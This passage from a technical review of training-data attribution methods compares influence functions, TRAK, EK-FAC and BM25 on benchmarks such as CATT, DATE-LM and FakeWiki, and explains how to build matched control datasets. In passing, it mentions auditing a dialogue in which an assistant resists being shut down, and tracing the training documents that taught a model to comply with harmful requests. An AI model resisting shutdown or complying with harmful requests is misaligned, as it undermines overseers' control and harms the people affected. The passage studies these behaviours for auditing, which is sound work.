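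Recall may have fallen partly because the model saw each document fewer times when more documents repeated a fact. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw a fact's document 200 times when there was only one, but saw each document four times when there were 50. TRAK also compresses its gradients before comparing them, and much of the fall in its recall seems to come from that compression. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

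The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but not for EK-FAC. With ten documents per function, its recall was 0.62 for 25 functions, 0.67 for 50 and 0.22 for 100.

BM25's high scores are weak evidence that it can find causes, because each function's unique name appears in both the query and the true documents, as do the property words for the routing rules. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests where shared words are a less reliable guide. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier designed FakeWiki, the collection of fabricated articles in *DataDignity*, with this aim.

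### Evidence in a few tokens

Yu and colleagues split each document's score into one score per token to see why gradient methods miss documents that plainly state the answer. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, so its score is the average of its token scores. They found that the useful evidence is in a few tokens and that averaging over the whole document obscures it, an effect they call dilution.

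Suppose a Tolbeck document has 300 tokens. The five tokens where it mentions granite score 2 each, and the other 295 score −0.02 each. The total is 4.1, so the average is about 0.014. An unrelated document in which every token scores 0.03 would rank higher. If the method averages only the ten highest token scores, the Tolbeck document gets 0.99 and the unrelated one still gets 0.03.

Averaging token scores also explains part of the harm from distractors and the apparent confusion between true documents and look-alikes, because it favors short documents. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 250, so a few high-scoring tokens raise a distractor's average much more. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores instead, EK-FAC's mean recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

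### Why confident predictions lose their gradient

Dilution would matter less if the tokens that state the fact had high scores, but the usual loss scales each token's gradient by one minus the token's probability, a factor that comes from how the model computes probabilities.

A model first gives every possible token i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

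pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the token that actually comes next, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is p_y − 1 for the correct token's logit and pᵢ for each of the others. Suppose the correct token is granite, and the model gives granite a probability of 0.98, brick 0.015 and marble 0.005. The gradient over these three logits is (−0.02, 0.015, 0.005). As the probability of granite approaches 1, all three numbers approach zero. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the same factor of 1 − p in an analysis of fine-tuning losses, where it measures the prediction error.

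The shrinkage is useful during training, because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts. To keep such tokens from dropping out of a document's score, Yu and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the negative log-odds:

L_odds = −log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) = −z_y + log Σⱼ≠y exp(zⱼ)

The second sum leaves out the correct token. The derivative is now −1 for the correct token and pᵢ/(1 − p_y) for each of the others, so the example becomes (−1, 0.75, 0.25). This is the earlier gradient divided by 0.02, which gives the general relation:

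∇L = (1 − p_y) · ∇L_odds

The relation also holds for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, because both losses affect the parameters through the same logits. Each token's gradient keeps the same direction, but tokens the model predicts confidently now get much more weight when the method combines the gradients of a document's tokens.

TRAK also uses log-odds gradients, but multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, to bring the result back in line with cross-entropy. This correction ruined its ranking in the tests with distractors. The model had memorised the fact documents but predicted the distractors less well, so the factor was below 0.01 for the fact documents and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. Dropping the correction raised TRAK's recall from 0.01 to 0.85 with one document per function, but made no difference with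 50.

Yu and colleagues then tested the new loss and top-token scoring separately and together. The table shows Recall@N for the simple product of the two gradients and for EK-FAC, averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Method | Standard score | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
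| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Gradient product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | Gradient product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one example from the routing task, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds moved a true document from 1,499th of 1,500 to 12th. The document's highest-scoring tokens changed from irrelevant item names to mostly the words for the outcome.

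The perfect scores on the function task probably overstate the improvement. Without distractors, an answer such as v7 appears only in the documents about f7, so a method can find them all by looking for the answer. A distractor contains the answer only once, while a fact document repeats it several times, which helps any score that averages several top tokens. In the routing task, every document mentions both Cedar and Birch, so the answer alone can't identify the right ones. EK-FAC scored highest of the gradient methods on that task, at 0.55.

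Top-token scoring also requires choosing the number of tokens. The best number was larger for the routing rules than for the functions, and outside a benchmark the true documents aren't known, so they can't guide the choice.

### Does better recovery mean better causes?

The model wasn't trained with the log-odds loss, so a score built from that loss doesn't estimate quite what the influence-function formula was derived to estimate. Higher recall therefore doesn't guarantee that the top documents matter more to the model. Yu and colleagues checked whether they did by removing documents from FTRACE's real facts and retraining, following a procedure from *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of that name.

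Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter version of mT5 on all 1.56 million examples and picked 50 facts that it had learned. According to the annotations, 11,522 training examples state those facts. They used each method to choose the same number of examples to remove, less than 1% of the data, by taking its highest-ranked documents for each fact in turn. They then trained the model again without those examples, using eight seeds, and compared each run with a full-data run that used the same seed. The models trained on the full data answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, rather than 100%, because changing the seed alone changes which facts a model gets right.

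| Who or what chose the removed examples | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Gradient product, standard | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient product, both changes | 18% | 23 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 28% | 46 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| The annotations | 100% | 9 |

The results for BM25 and the annotations are less certain because they come from three seeds instead of eight. Nearly all of the improvement came from the log-odds loss. EK-FAC reached 44 points with that loss alone, and top-token scoring added two more.

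In the last row, removing every example known to state the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected, which included just over a quarter of those, lowered it by 46. This makes BM25's earlier win on FTRACE much weaker evidence in its favor, because BM25 is good at finding sentences that state a fact, and on this dataset the model's answer mostly doesn't depend on those sentences. *TRAK* had found the same pattern, according to Yu and colleagues.

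This is partly because the removed documents also taught the model how to answer a type of question. Removing the documents chosen by EK-FAC with both changes lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, by 14 points. Removing the annotated examples lowered it by only 1 point. The model may also have retained some knowledge of the facts from pretraining, and removing fine-tuning examples can't erase that knowledge.

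This test measures the effect of removing the documents a method ranks highest. It doesn't check whether the scores predict the size of an effect. The linear datamodeling score is designed for that, and compares predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

### Longer answers and pretraining

CATT's queries all have one-token answers, so it doesn't test whether a method can combine evidence for many tokens. An auditor would have to do this to explain a whole paragraph, or a dialogue in which an assistant resists being shut down. CATT's fine-tuning was also narrow enough to damage the models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the original model answered 49.5% of the questions correctly, while the three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested answered between 19.7% and 33.9% correctly.

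Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead tested models trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, using the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They removed text from the corpus rather than planting any. They picked a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences that contained it, and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. For each query, they ranked training sentences by the influence score for the correct version (such as "The boy hurt himself") minus the score for an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself").

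Precision@10 depended heavily on the pattern. It reached 86% for phrases like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in a model trained on a broad corpus and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, partly because the subtraction cancels the words that the two versions share, but it scored 100% on words like "himself".

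Even here, a sentence counted as a miss may well have helped the model answer if it mentioned one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two, and only 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported the facts, including many that mentioned only one of the two things, had lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model could evidently get many of its answers from other text. Some top sentences were little more than a place and a date, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. They trained each model with only one seed, so the size of these differences could change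 with another run.

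## Can a method tell the true source from conflicting or look-alike documents?

If only 50 documents in a corpus contain the town name "Tolbeck", BM25 ranks them first for any query that includes it. High recovery on such a test can't show whether a method estimates influence or only matches words.

Experimenters can make word matching less useful in several ways:

- They can paraphrase the sources, for instance by calling the town hall "the council's seat".
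- They can add look-alike documents on the same topic without the answer, such as the Tolbeck bus timetable.
- They can add a conflicting group, which states a different answer in almost the same words.
- They can reword the query, for instance by asking which stone a mason would need to repair the council's seat.

These changes work best together. Paraphrasing alone leaves the name Tolbeck in place, and look-alikes alone didn't stop BM25 from succeeding on CATT, where each function still had a unique name.

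### Granite against basalt

Suppose the experimenter copies 20 of the Tolbeck documents, changes "granite" to "basalt" in each, and adds the copies to the training data. The trained model gives granite a probability of 0.70, basalt 0.25 and brick 0.05, so it answers "granite". The basalt documents are nearly identical to the documents that taught this answer, but they made it less likely. An accurate attribution method should therefore give them negative influence scores, which predict that removing them would make "granite" more likely.

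The gradients at the word for the stone show where the negative sign comes from. Over the logits of granite, basalt and brick, the query's gradient is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05). A granite document has the same gradient at that word if the text before it is the same, and the product of the two is 0.155. A basalt document has (0.70, −0.75, 0.05), and the product is −0.395. If the query's answer is a and the document states a different answer b, the product is

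Σᵢ pᵢ² − p_a − p_b

The sum of squares can't be larger than the largest probability. So if a is the model's most likely answer, the product is at most −p_b, which is negative. If a is an unlikely answer, the product can be positive. For example, if the model gave brick a probability of 0.80 and the two stones 0.10 each, the product for the answer "granite" and a basalt document would be 0.46. The basalt document lowers the probability of brick, which raises the probability of granite as well as basalt.

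These numbers cover only one word. The rest of a basalt document is ordinary text about Tolbeck, and its tokens may have positive scores that outweigh the negative one.

### Why the sign tests more than the rank

A method might score the granite documents at 0.9, the basalt documents at 0.8 and everything else below 0.1. Its Recall@50 would be 1, even though its scores would present the basalt documents as important causes of the answer "granite". BM25 would produce a similar pattern of scores if the query included the answer, because the word "granite" would put the granite documents slightly ahead. But BM25 adds up word weights that are normally positive, so it can pass a test of rank but cannot show that a document made an answer less likely, as a test of sign requires.

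Absolute scores hide this failure because they drop the sign. Schoenegger and Roth distinguish the most influential documents (largest absolute scores) from the most helpful (most positive scores) and the most harmful (most negative scores). In the Tolbeck example, ranking by absolute score puts the basalt documents (0.395) above the granite ones (0.155). A method that wrongly scored the basalt documents +0.395 instead of −0.395 would produce the same ranking.

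Schoenegger and Roth use signed scores and assume that training on similar text is more likely to lower the loss than training on unrelated text. This assumption is reasonable for most documents but not for a conflicting group.

The sign of a score also depends on where the method sets zero. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* subtracts the average score of all training examples from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A negative score then means only that an example helped less than average, so a sign test should use the scores from before this subtraction. Dividing each gradient by its length doesn't affect the test, because it changes no signs.

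A method could still pass the sign test by favouring any document that contains the word "granite". To rule this out, the experimenter can mention granite in the basalt documents, for instance by saying that the granite quarry had closed and the builders used basalt instead. The experimenter can also score the answer "basalt" for the same prompt, which should give the basalt documents positive scores and the granite documents negative ones.

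This second check needs more than two possible answers. *AIDE* (2024), a paper on explaining classifiers, proves that with two classes, an example that strongly opposes one answer strongly supports the other. The signs then reverse automatically for any gradient method. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so a document can raise or lower the probability of both answers at once.

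### Subtracting the rival answer

A document that taught the model to expect some kind of stone would make both "granite" and "basalt" more likely. The experimenter can cancel such shared effects by subtracting a document's score for "basalt" from its score for "granite". At the word for the stone, this difference is 1 − p_granite + p_basalt for a granite document (0.55 in the example) and −(1 − p_basalt + p_granite) for a basalt document (−1.45). The difference is correctly positive for the granite document and negative for the basalt document whatever the probabilities are, even when the model expects "brick".

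Sindlinger and colleagues used this subtraction for grammatical patterns and facts. They also required that, across the training data as a whole, the difference be well above zero for sentences that contain the tested pattern and show no general preference for the other sentences.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, builds the comparison into the query. It defines a margin m as the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and uses −log σ(m) as the query loss, where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It doesn't use accuracy because a right-or-wrong score gives no usable gradient. For a single pair of sentences, this loss ranks documents exactly as plain subtraction does, because its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by a single number. Over many pairs, it gives more weight to those where the model assigns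 the correct sentence a lower probability than the incorrect one, or only a slightly higher one.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested attribution methods on conflicting canaries. They used XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries, and picked four pairs of places, such as England and China. Where "England" appeared in both the article and the summary, they changed it to "China" in the summary with probability one half. This produced 2,383 wrong summaries, about 1.2% of the data, alongside a similar number of correct ones. A model fine-tuned on the mixture made the same mistake. TracIn and an embedding-based method were worse than BM25 at finding the altered summaries.

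Their own method trains two copies of the finished model for a few steps each, one on the corrected summaries and the other on the wrong ones. It then scores each training example by how much higher its loss is under the corrected copy than under the other. A high-scoring example probably supports the error. A small neural network then learns to separate the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest. The method reached a mean average precision of 0.93.

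Ladhak and colleagues call the subtraction critical in practice, but the 0.93 also reflects their other two changes. The country named in an altered summary may also be missing from its article, and the neural network could learn to detect that mismatch without tracing influence. Retraining gives better evidence of a causal effect. Removing the examples the method flagged and retraining cut invented names by 70% on a set of New York Times summaries with naturally occurring errors, compared with 20% for the best of the other methods.

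### Swapped facts in DATE-LM

DATE-LM's factual task also relies on swapped names. Jiao and colleagues took simple facts whose answers were one of 20 randomly chosen entities and held out 10% of the facts. In half of the rest, they replaced each answer consistently, for example changing Microsoft to Google, piano to guitar and NATO to FIFA. The other half kept the true answers, so each group of swapped facts had a conflicting group in the same training data. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training examples.

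The queries come from the held-out facts, so no training document answers them directly. In one training example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. When asked where Pietro Ferrero died, the model also answers Canada instead of Italy. The method has to find the documents with the same swap, which may share little more than the word "Canada" with the query. Jiao and colleagues used only queries for which the model gave the swapped answer in all five attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer for 43.6% of the held-out facts, compared with 1.9% without this training data. The two smaller models gave it for 9.1% and 13.6%.

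The table shows Recall@50 followed by the mean reciprocal rank. The angle between gradients ignores their length. LESS also compares angles, but first rescales the gradients as the training optimiser does. DataInf is an approximation of the influence function that takes less compute. Jiao and colleagues didn't run DataInf or EK-FAC on the largest model because of the compute required.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
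|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 / 0.771 | 0.236 / 0.683 | 0.313 / 0.826 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.376 / 0.790 | 0.552 / 0.758 | 0.625 / 0.965 |
| LESS | 0.500 / 0.772 | 0.573 / 0.807 | 0.491 / 0.991 |
| Gradient angle | 0.493 / 0.836 | 0.584 / 0.839 | 0.626 / 0.970 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 / 0.768 | 0.465 / 0.786 | 0.226 / 0.303 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 / 0.766 | 0.485 / 0.881 | not run |
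| DataInf | 0.472 / 0.765 | 0.475 / 0.785 | not run |

BM25 beat every gradient method on FTRACE, but here it had the lowest recall on both small models. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently outperform the retrieval baselines, but that is too strong for the largest model. On that model, comparing internal states did as well as comparing gradient angles, and the gradient product did worse than BM25.

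An average swap has about 62 training examples, so even a perfect ranking could place only about 80% of them in the top 50. On the largest model, LESS nearly always ranked a swapped example first, but its top 50 included only about half of the swapped examples. The benchmark reports only ranks, so it doesn't show whether the examples with the true answer got negative scores.

### Removing the top ten

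Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and trained again. The table shows how often the retrained model still gave the swapped answer. Before the removal, the models always gave it for these queries, a rate of 1.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
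| LESS | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 |
| Gradient angle | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Gradient product | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
| EK-FAC | 0.155 | 0.148 | not run |
| DataInf | 0.155 | 0.194 | not run |

On the largest model, gradient angles and internal states had almost the same recall, but removing the examples chosen by gradient angle left a rate of 0.010, compared with 0.202 for internal states. The two methods may therefore find similar numbers of swapped examples but differ in how much the model depends on the ones they rank highest.

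The size of the drop from 1 is harder to interpret. Jiao and colleagues selected queries that one particular model always answered with the swap. A new model would probably miss some of them even with nothing removed, and the comparison includes no run with randomly chosen examples removed. The averages come from five rounds of answers, which don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The held-out set also has only about 275 facts, so Pythia-1B had at most about 25 queries, and its difference between 0.124 and 0.133 is less than one answer.

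Jiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on FTRACE's real facts. When they removed the examples that LESS ranked highest, Pythia-1B got 36.7% of the facts right, compared with 49.3% when they removed BM25's top-ranked examples, although BM25 had found far more of the supporting documents.

### Refusals as look-alikes

DATE-LM's toxicity task tests whether a method can find the documents that taught a model to comply with harmful requests. The training data has 10,000 ordinary dialogues and between 66 and 97 unsafe ones, taken from one of three datasets. The harder version adds between 66 and 121 dialogues in which an assistant refuses a similar request. These refusals resemble the unsafe dialogues in topic and style but teach the opposite reply, so they are both look-alike and conflicting documents. An accurate method should generally give the refusals negative influence scores for a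 query in which the assistant complies.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient angle | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

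Jiao and colleagues examined the top 100 documents for Llama-3.2-1B and found that the attribution methods had misclassified many refusals as unsafe dialogues. WildGuard and Llama-Guard, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, made far fewer of these errors because they can recognise a refusal as safe. This makes them better filters, but they don't use the model under study, so they would flag the same dialogue whether or not that model had been trained on it.

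The drop was uneven across datasets. LESS fell from 0.767 to 0.114 on JailbreakBench but rose from 0.615 to 0.744 on XSTest. This may be partly because adding refusals to the training data changes the model as well as the list of candidates.

These scores also depend on using prewritten unsafe replies as queries. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia-1B's own unsafe replies instead, in the version without refusals, LESS's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002, below the roughly 0.007 expected from a random ranking. They suggest that the model's replies produce noisy gradients. This drop is a serious problem for auditing, which usually aims to explain something the model itself wrote.

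Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models after removing the 30 highest-ranked documents, again without refusals in the data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how harmful the replies were. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, the share of replies with the worst rating was 60.0% after training on all the data and 56.0% after training only on ordinary dialogues. It fell to 55.3% after removing LESS's top 30 documents but rose to 74.0% after removing the top 30 ranked by internal states. The internal-state ranking was nearly perfect on this dataset, so almost all of those 30 documents must have been unsafe, and removing them is unlikely to have made the model more harmful. The increase is probably noise, since the held-out set has only 30 prompts. The results therefore give little support to the claim that LESS improves safety more than the other methods.

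### FakeWiki

FakeWiki combines more of these safeguards than DATE-LM. Li and colleagues had three language models write encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and kept 3,537 after removing near-duplicates and articles whose titles seemed to refer to something real. Each article has five questions with answers of at most five words.

They also wrote three kinds of variants. Paraphrases state the same facts in different words. "Retro-generated" documents hide the five answers in an article on an unrelated topic, for instance in a footnote or a figure caption. "Anti-documents" are look-alikes that keep the article's topic and most of its wording but delete or change the relevant facts, so that none of the questions can be answered correctly. An anti-document with a changed fact also conflicts with the original.

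Li and colleagues trained nine models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and all the variants, but not on the questions. They then asked the models each question in its plain form and four reworded forms. The method had to find the original article, a paraphrase or a retro-generated document.

Li and colleagues compared eleven retrieval baselines with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the reply and the model's internal states when it reads each document. ScoringModel is a ranker trained on questions with known sources to score each reply's source above other documents, including the anti-documents. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

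The table shows Recall@10 as a percentage, averaged over the nine models. Recall is defined more loosely here than in DATE-LM, because a query counts as a success if any of its valid sources is in the top ten. The baseline column shows the best of the eleven baselines for each model and type of question.

| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
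| Words replaced by unrelated ones, with a key | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Placed in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

All three averages fell for every kind of reworded question, most of all for indirect ones. But individual baselines sometimes improved. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score of a text-embedding method given only the model's answer rose from 3.7 on plain questions to 35.7 when words were replaced. The advantage of training a ranker also varied a lot between models. On plain questions to TinyLlama, the smallest model, ScoringModel scored 78.2, but a standard text-embedding method given both the question and the answer scored 77.1.

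Recall@10 is a weak test of whether a method can resist anti-documents, because a query still succeeds if an anti-document ranks first and the real article second. Recall@1 is stricter. For plain questions to Qwen3-8B, the best baseline scored 43.1 on Recall@10 but 12.5 on Recall@1, while ScoringModel scored 78.1 and 59.5. ScoringModel was clearly better at ranking a true source first, though these figures don't show how often an anti-document took first place when a true source didn't. An auditor would also rarely have the labelled examples needed to train such a ranker for a real corpus.

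FakeWiki tests whether a method can identify a source that supports the answer, not whether that source influenced the model. Its labels mark which documents contain the answer, and ScoringModel learned to predict those labels. None of the eleven baselines estimates influence from gradients, and Li and colleagues didn't retrain any model without the top-ranked documents. They state that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim". The original article, its paraphrase and its retro-generated version could all have taught the model the same answer, so a test of influence would have to replace all three before retraining.

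## How is a matched control dataset built?

An experimenter who removes documents from the training data has to decide whether to replace them and with what. Deleting them without replacement takes less work than finding or writing a matched control, but it changes much more than the tested content.

### What deletion changes

The 50 Tolbeck documents contain 15,000 tokens, or 0.0015% of the invented billion-token corpus, so deleting them hardly affects the amount of training. But training programs pack documents into fixed-length sequences, so deleting one 300-token document moves all later text forward by 300 tokens. Every later sequence then starts and ends in a different place, and some documents are used in an earlier training step. Data order affects the finished model, so the comparison mixes the effect of removing the 50 documents with the effect of rearranging the rest.

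Large deletions have more side effects. Removing a tenth of the corpus means either training for a tenth fewer steps or repeating more of the remaining text. Training for fewer steps changes the learning rate too, because its schedule usually depends on the length of the run. The deletion also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics and sources. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) warn about these side effects in *Rewriting History* and mention an earlier study of fact learning that removed 30% of the pretraining data.

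Nadkarni and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much their document swaps changed word frequencies. The divergence is 0 when two collections use every token equally often and 1 when they share no tokens. In their experiments with OLMo 2, an open model, the divergence was at most 0.017 when they replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 0.096 when they replaced every document that mentioned either half.

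Deletion can also improve some of a model's answers. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the fact-supporting sentences and with its data in a separate order, and it got some facts right that the full model got wrong. They explain that deleting the sentences about Warsaw also removed it as a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals, so the model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. To avoid shifting the whole corpus, they kept sentences that mentioned only one half of a fact if that name occurred at least 30,000 times.

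### Four replacements compared

The table shows which differences remain between the two training sets, besides the tested content, for each kind of replacement.

| Replacement | Tokens and steps | Position of later text | Topic and domain | Word frequencies | Other facts in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fewer | Shifted | Changed | Changed | Lost |
| Random documents | Same | Same if lengths match one by one | Changed | Changed | Lost |
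| Matched documents | Same | Same if lengths match one by one | Nearly the same | Slightly changed | Mostly lost, unless the match covers the same subject |
| Same documents, critical fact edited | Same if the edit keeps the length | Same if the edit keeps the length | Same | Changed only for the edited words | Kept |

Random replacement suits large removals, where finding a close match for every document would be difficult. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed the 9.30% of a pretraining corpus that a filter flagged as discussing AI, and replaced it with random samples from the rest. This kept the amount of text constant, but the new corpus also had less of whatever else the removed documents contained, such as technology news.

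Editing leaves the fewest differences, but an edit to common words can still affect the data widely. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. For their 1-billion-parameter model, one such swap changed 0.6% of the tokens and gave a divergence of 0.021. Replacing 6.1% of the tokens with other documents had given a divergence of only 0.011.

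An edit can also miss some of the text it is meant to change. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus in which a program replaced named entities with placeholders, using the same placeholder each time a name recurred in a document. A manual check of 50 documents suggested that the program had missed 10–13% of the mentions.

### Removing a construction from the training data

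Linguists have used controlled removal to study how models learn grammar. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a 100-million-word corpus. The phrase is odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of the corpus's utterances. After each removal, they repeated some of the remaining text so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

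A test item counted as correct only if the model preferred the proper phrase to all four corrupted versions, so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, averaged over three seeds, and models trained without the construction still scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald suspected that the models were generalising from related phrases, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". Removing related phrases as well made unseen examples of the construction less likely, by 36.5% on average in one case.

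To test whether any large removal would have harmed the models, Misra and Mahowald trained a control model without a random set of utterances that contained none of the suspected phrases. The set was as large as their biggest removal, at 571,874 utterances, or about 5% of the corpus. Removing it did much less harm than removing the phrases that mattered most. The random set was about nine times as large as the "a few days" group, so it is a demanding control for the amount of text removed. It doesn't control for topic or sentence length, because they matched only the number of tokens.

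They also adjusted for word frequencies in the measurement. Their score divides the probability a model gives a phrase by the probability expected from word frequencies in that model's own training corpus, then takes the logarithm and divides it by the phrase's length. The score therefore allows for a removal that makes a word such as "days" rarer. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) uses the same score to study the construction "let alone". One of its filtered corpora omits every sentence containing "let" or "alone", about 180,000 sentences.

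### Finding matched documents step by step

If the tested documents are natural text, the experimenter can look for controls in a large pool of documents that are not in the training data:

1. **Fix the tokenizer and the token budget.** The controls need the same total number of tokens as the tested group, counted with the tokenizer that the model will use. Word counts are only a rough guide, because a tokenizer may split an unfamiliar name into several tokens.
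2. **Stratify by source domain.** If the tested group has 30 news articles and 20 forum posts, the control group should too. The experimenter searches for each document's match only within its own domain.
3. **Find topical neighbours.** The experimenter compares the documents' embeddings and takes perhaps the 100 candidates closest to each tested document.
4. **Match on length and repetition.** Among the 100, the experimenter picks the unused candidate closest in length and in the share of phrases that recur within the document. Comparing logarithms of length treats 100 against 200 tokens as the same mismatch as 1,000 against 2,000.
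5. **Screen out the tested content.** If a chosen control contains the tested fact, the next closest candidate takes its place.
6. **Check the balance of the two groups.** If they differ too much on some property, the experimenter adds that property to step 4 and matches again.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, used several of these steps in a training experiment. They studied how often to repeat a small target dataset derived from Wikipedia when the rest of the training data is general web text. To test whether the topic of the web text mattered, they needed pools of it that differed in topic but were alike in form. A control for a planted fact would hold both topic and form constant.

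They ranked web documents by how close their embeddings were to the average embedding of 20,000 target documents. The top 20% counted as near and the bottom 40% as far. They then paired each near document with an unused far document of similar length, word variety and internal repetition. They standardised these three measures so that the one with the largest numbers wouldn't dominate the pairing. Finally, they removed any document that had more than half of its distinct eight-word sequences in common with a sample of the target data.

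The pools matched well on the properties Wang and Kanamori had targeted or screened. Internal repetition was 0.008 in both the near pool and the far pool, and overlap with the target in eight-word sequences was 0.005 in both. But 22.8% of the distinct word pairs in the far pool also occurred in the target sample, compared with 17.8% in the near pool. Sampling may explain part of this difference, because the figures come from the first 20,000 documents of each pool. A pool with 75% far documents had an overlap of 17.8%, while simple mixing would suggest about 21.5%.

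The mismatch limited what Wang and Kanamori could conclude. In every pool, the best number of repetitions for a small model was too high for a larger one, and reusing it did the most harm in the far pool. The greater harm there could reflect topic, shared word pairs or noise. A regression linked the harm to shared word pairs, but Wang and Kanamori point out that the link depends on just two of their twelve pools, and they don't treat it as causal.

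### Screening out the tested content

A search for exact strings misses facts that are worded differently. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing knowledge to pretraining data, gives the example of a text that refers to Donald Trump as "the 47th president". For Tolbeck, a search for "granite" would miss a letter about "the speckled grey stone from the quarry".

A classifier can catch such cases, but it also flags many harmless documents. *DETER* (2026) describes one that scored documents for medical content. Removing the highest-scoring documents, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens, took out 99% of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the removed documents were medical. At the threshold that best balanced missed medical documents against wrongly flagged ones, 15% of the medical documents stayed in.

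It makes sense to screen candidate controls very strictly, as long as enough close matches remain, because any candidate that contains the tested fact and is missed by the screen puts that fact in the control dataset. False alarms matter less here than when deleting text from a corpus, since a harmless candidate that is rejected can be replaced with the next best match, and a large pool has plenty.

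Researchers can also measure how much the missed cases matter. Misra and Mahowald's search found 17 of 18 examples in a final hand-checked sample, so some probably stayed in the corpus. They assumed it had missed 300, which they considered a high estimate. To see what 300 examples could teach a model, they replaced 300 of the phrases they had found with an ungrammatical version, such as "five beautiful a days". This barely changed the models' accuracy on either the proper phrase or the ungrammatical one, so 300 missed examples probably couldn't explain the 47%.

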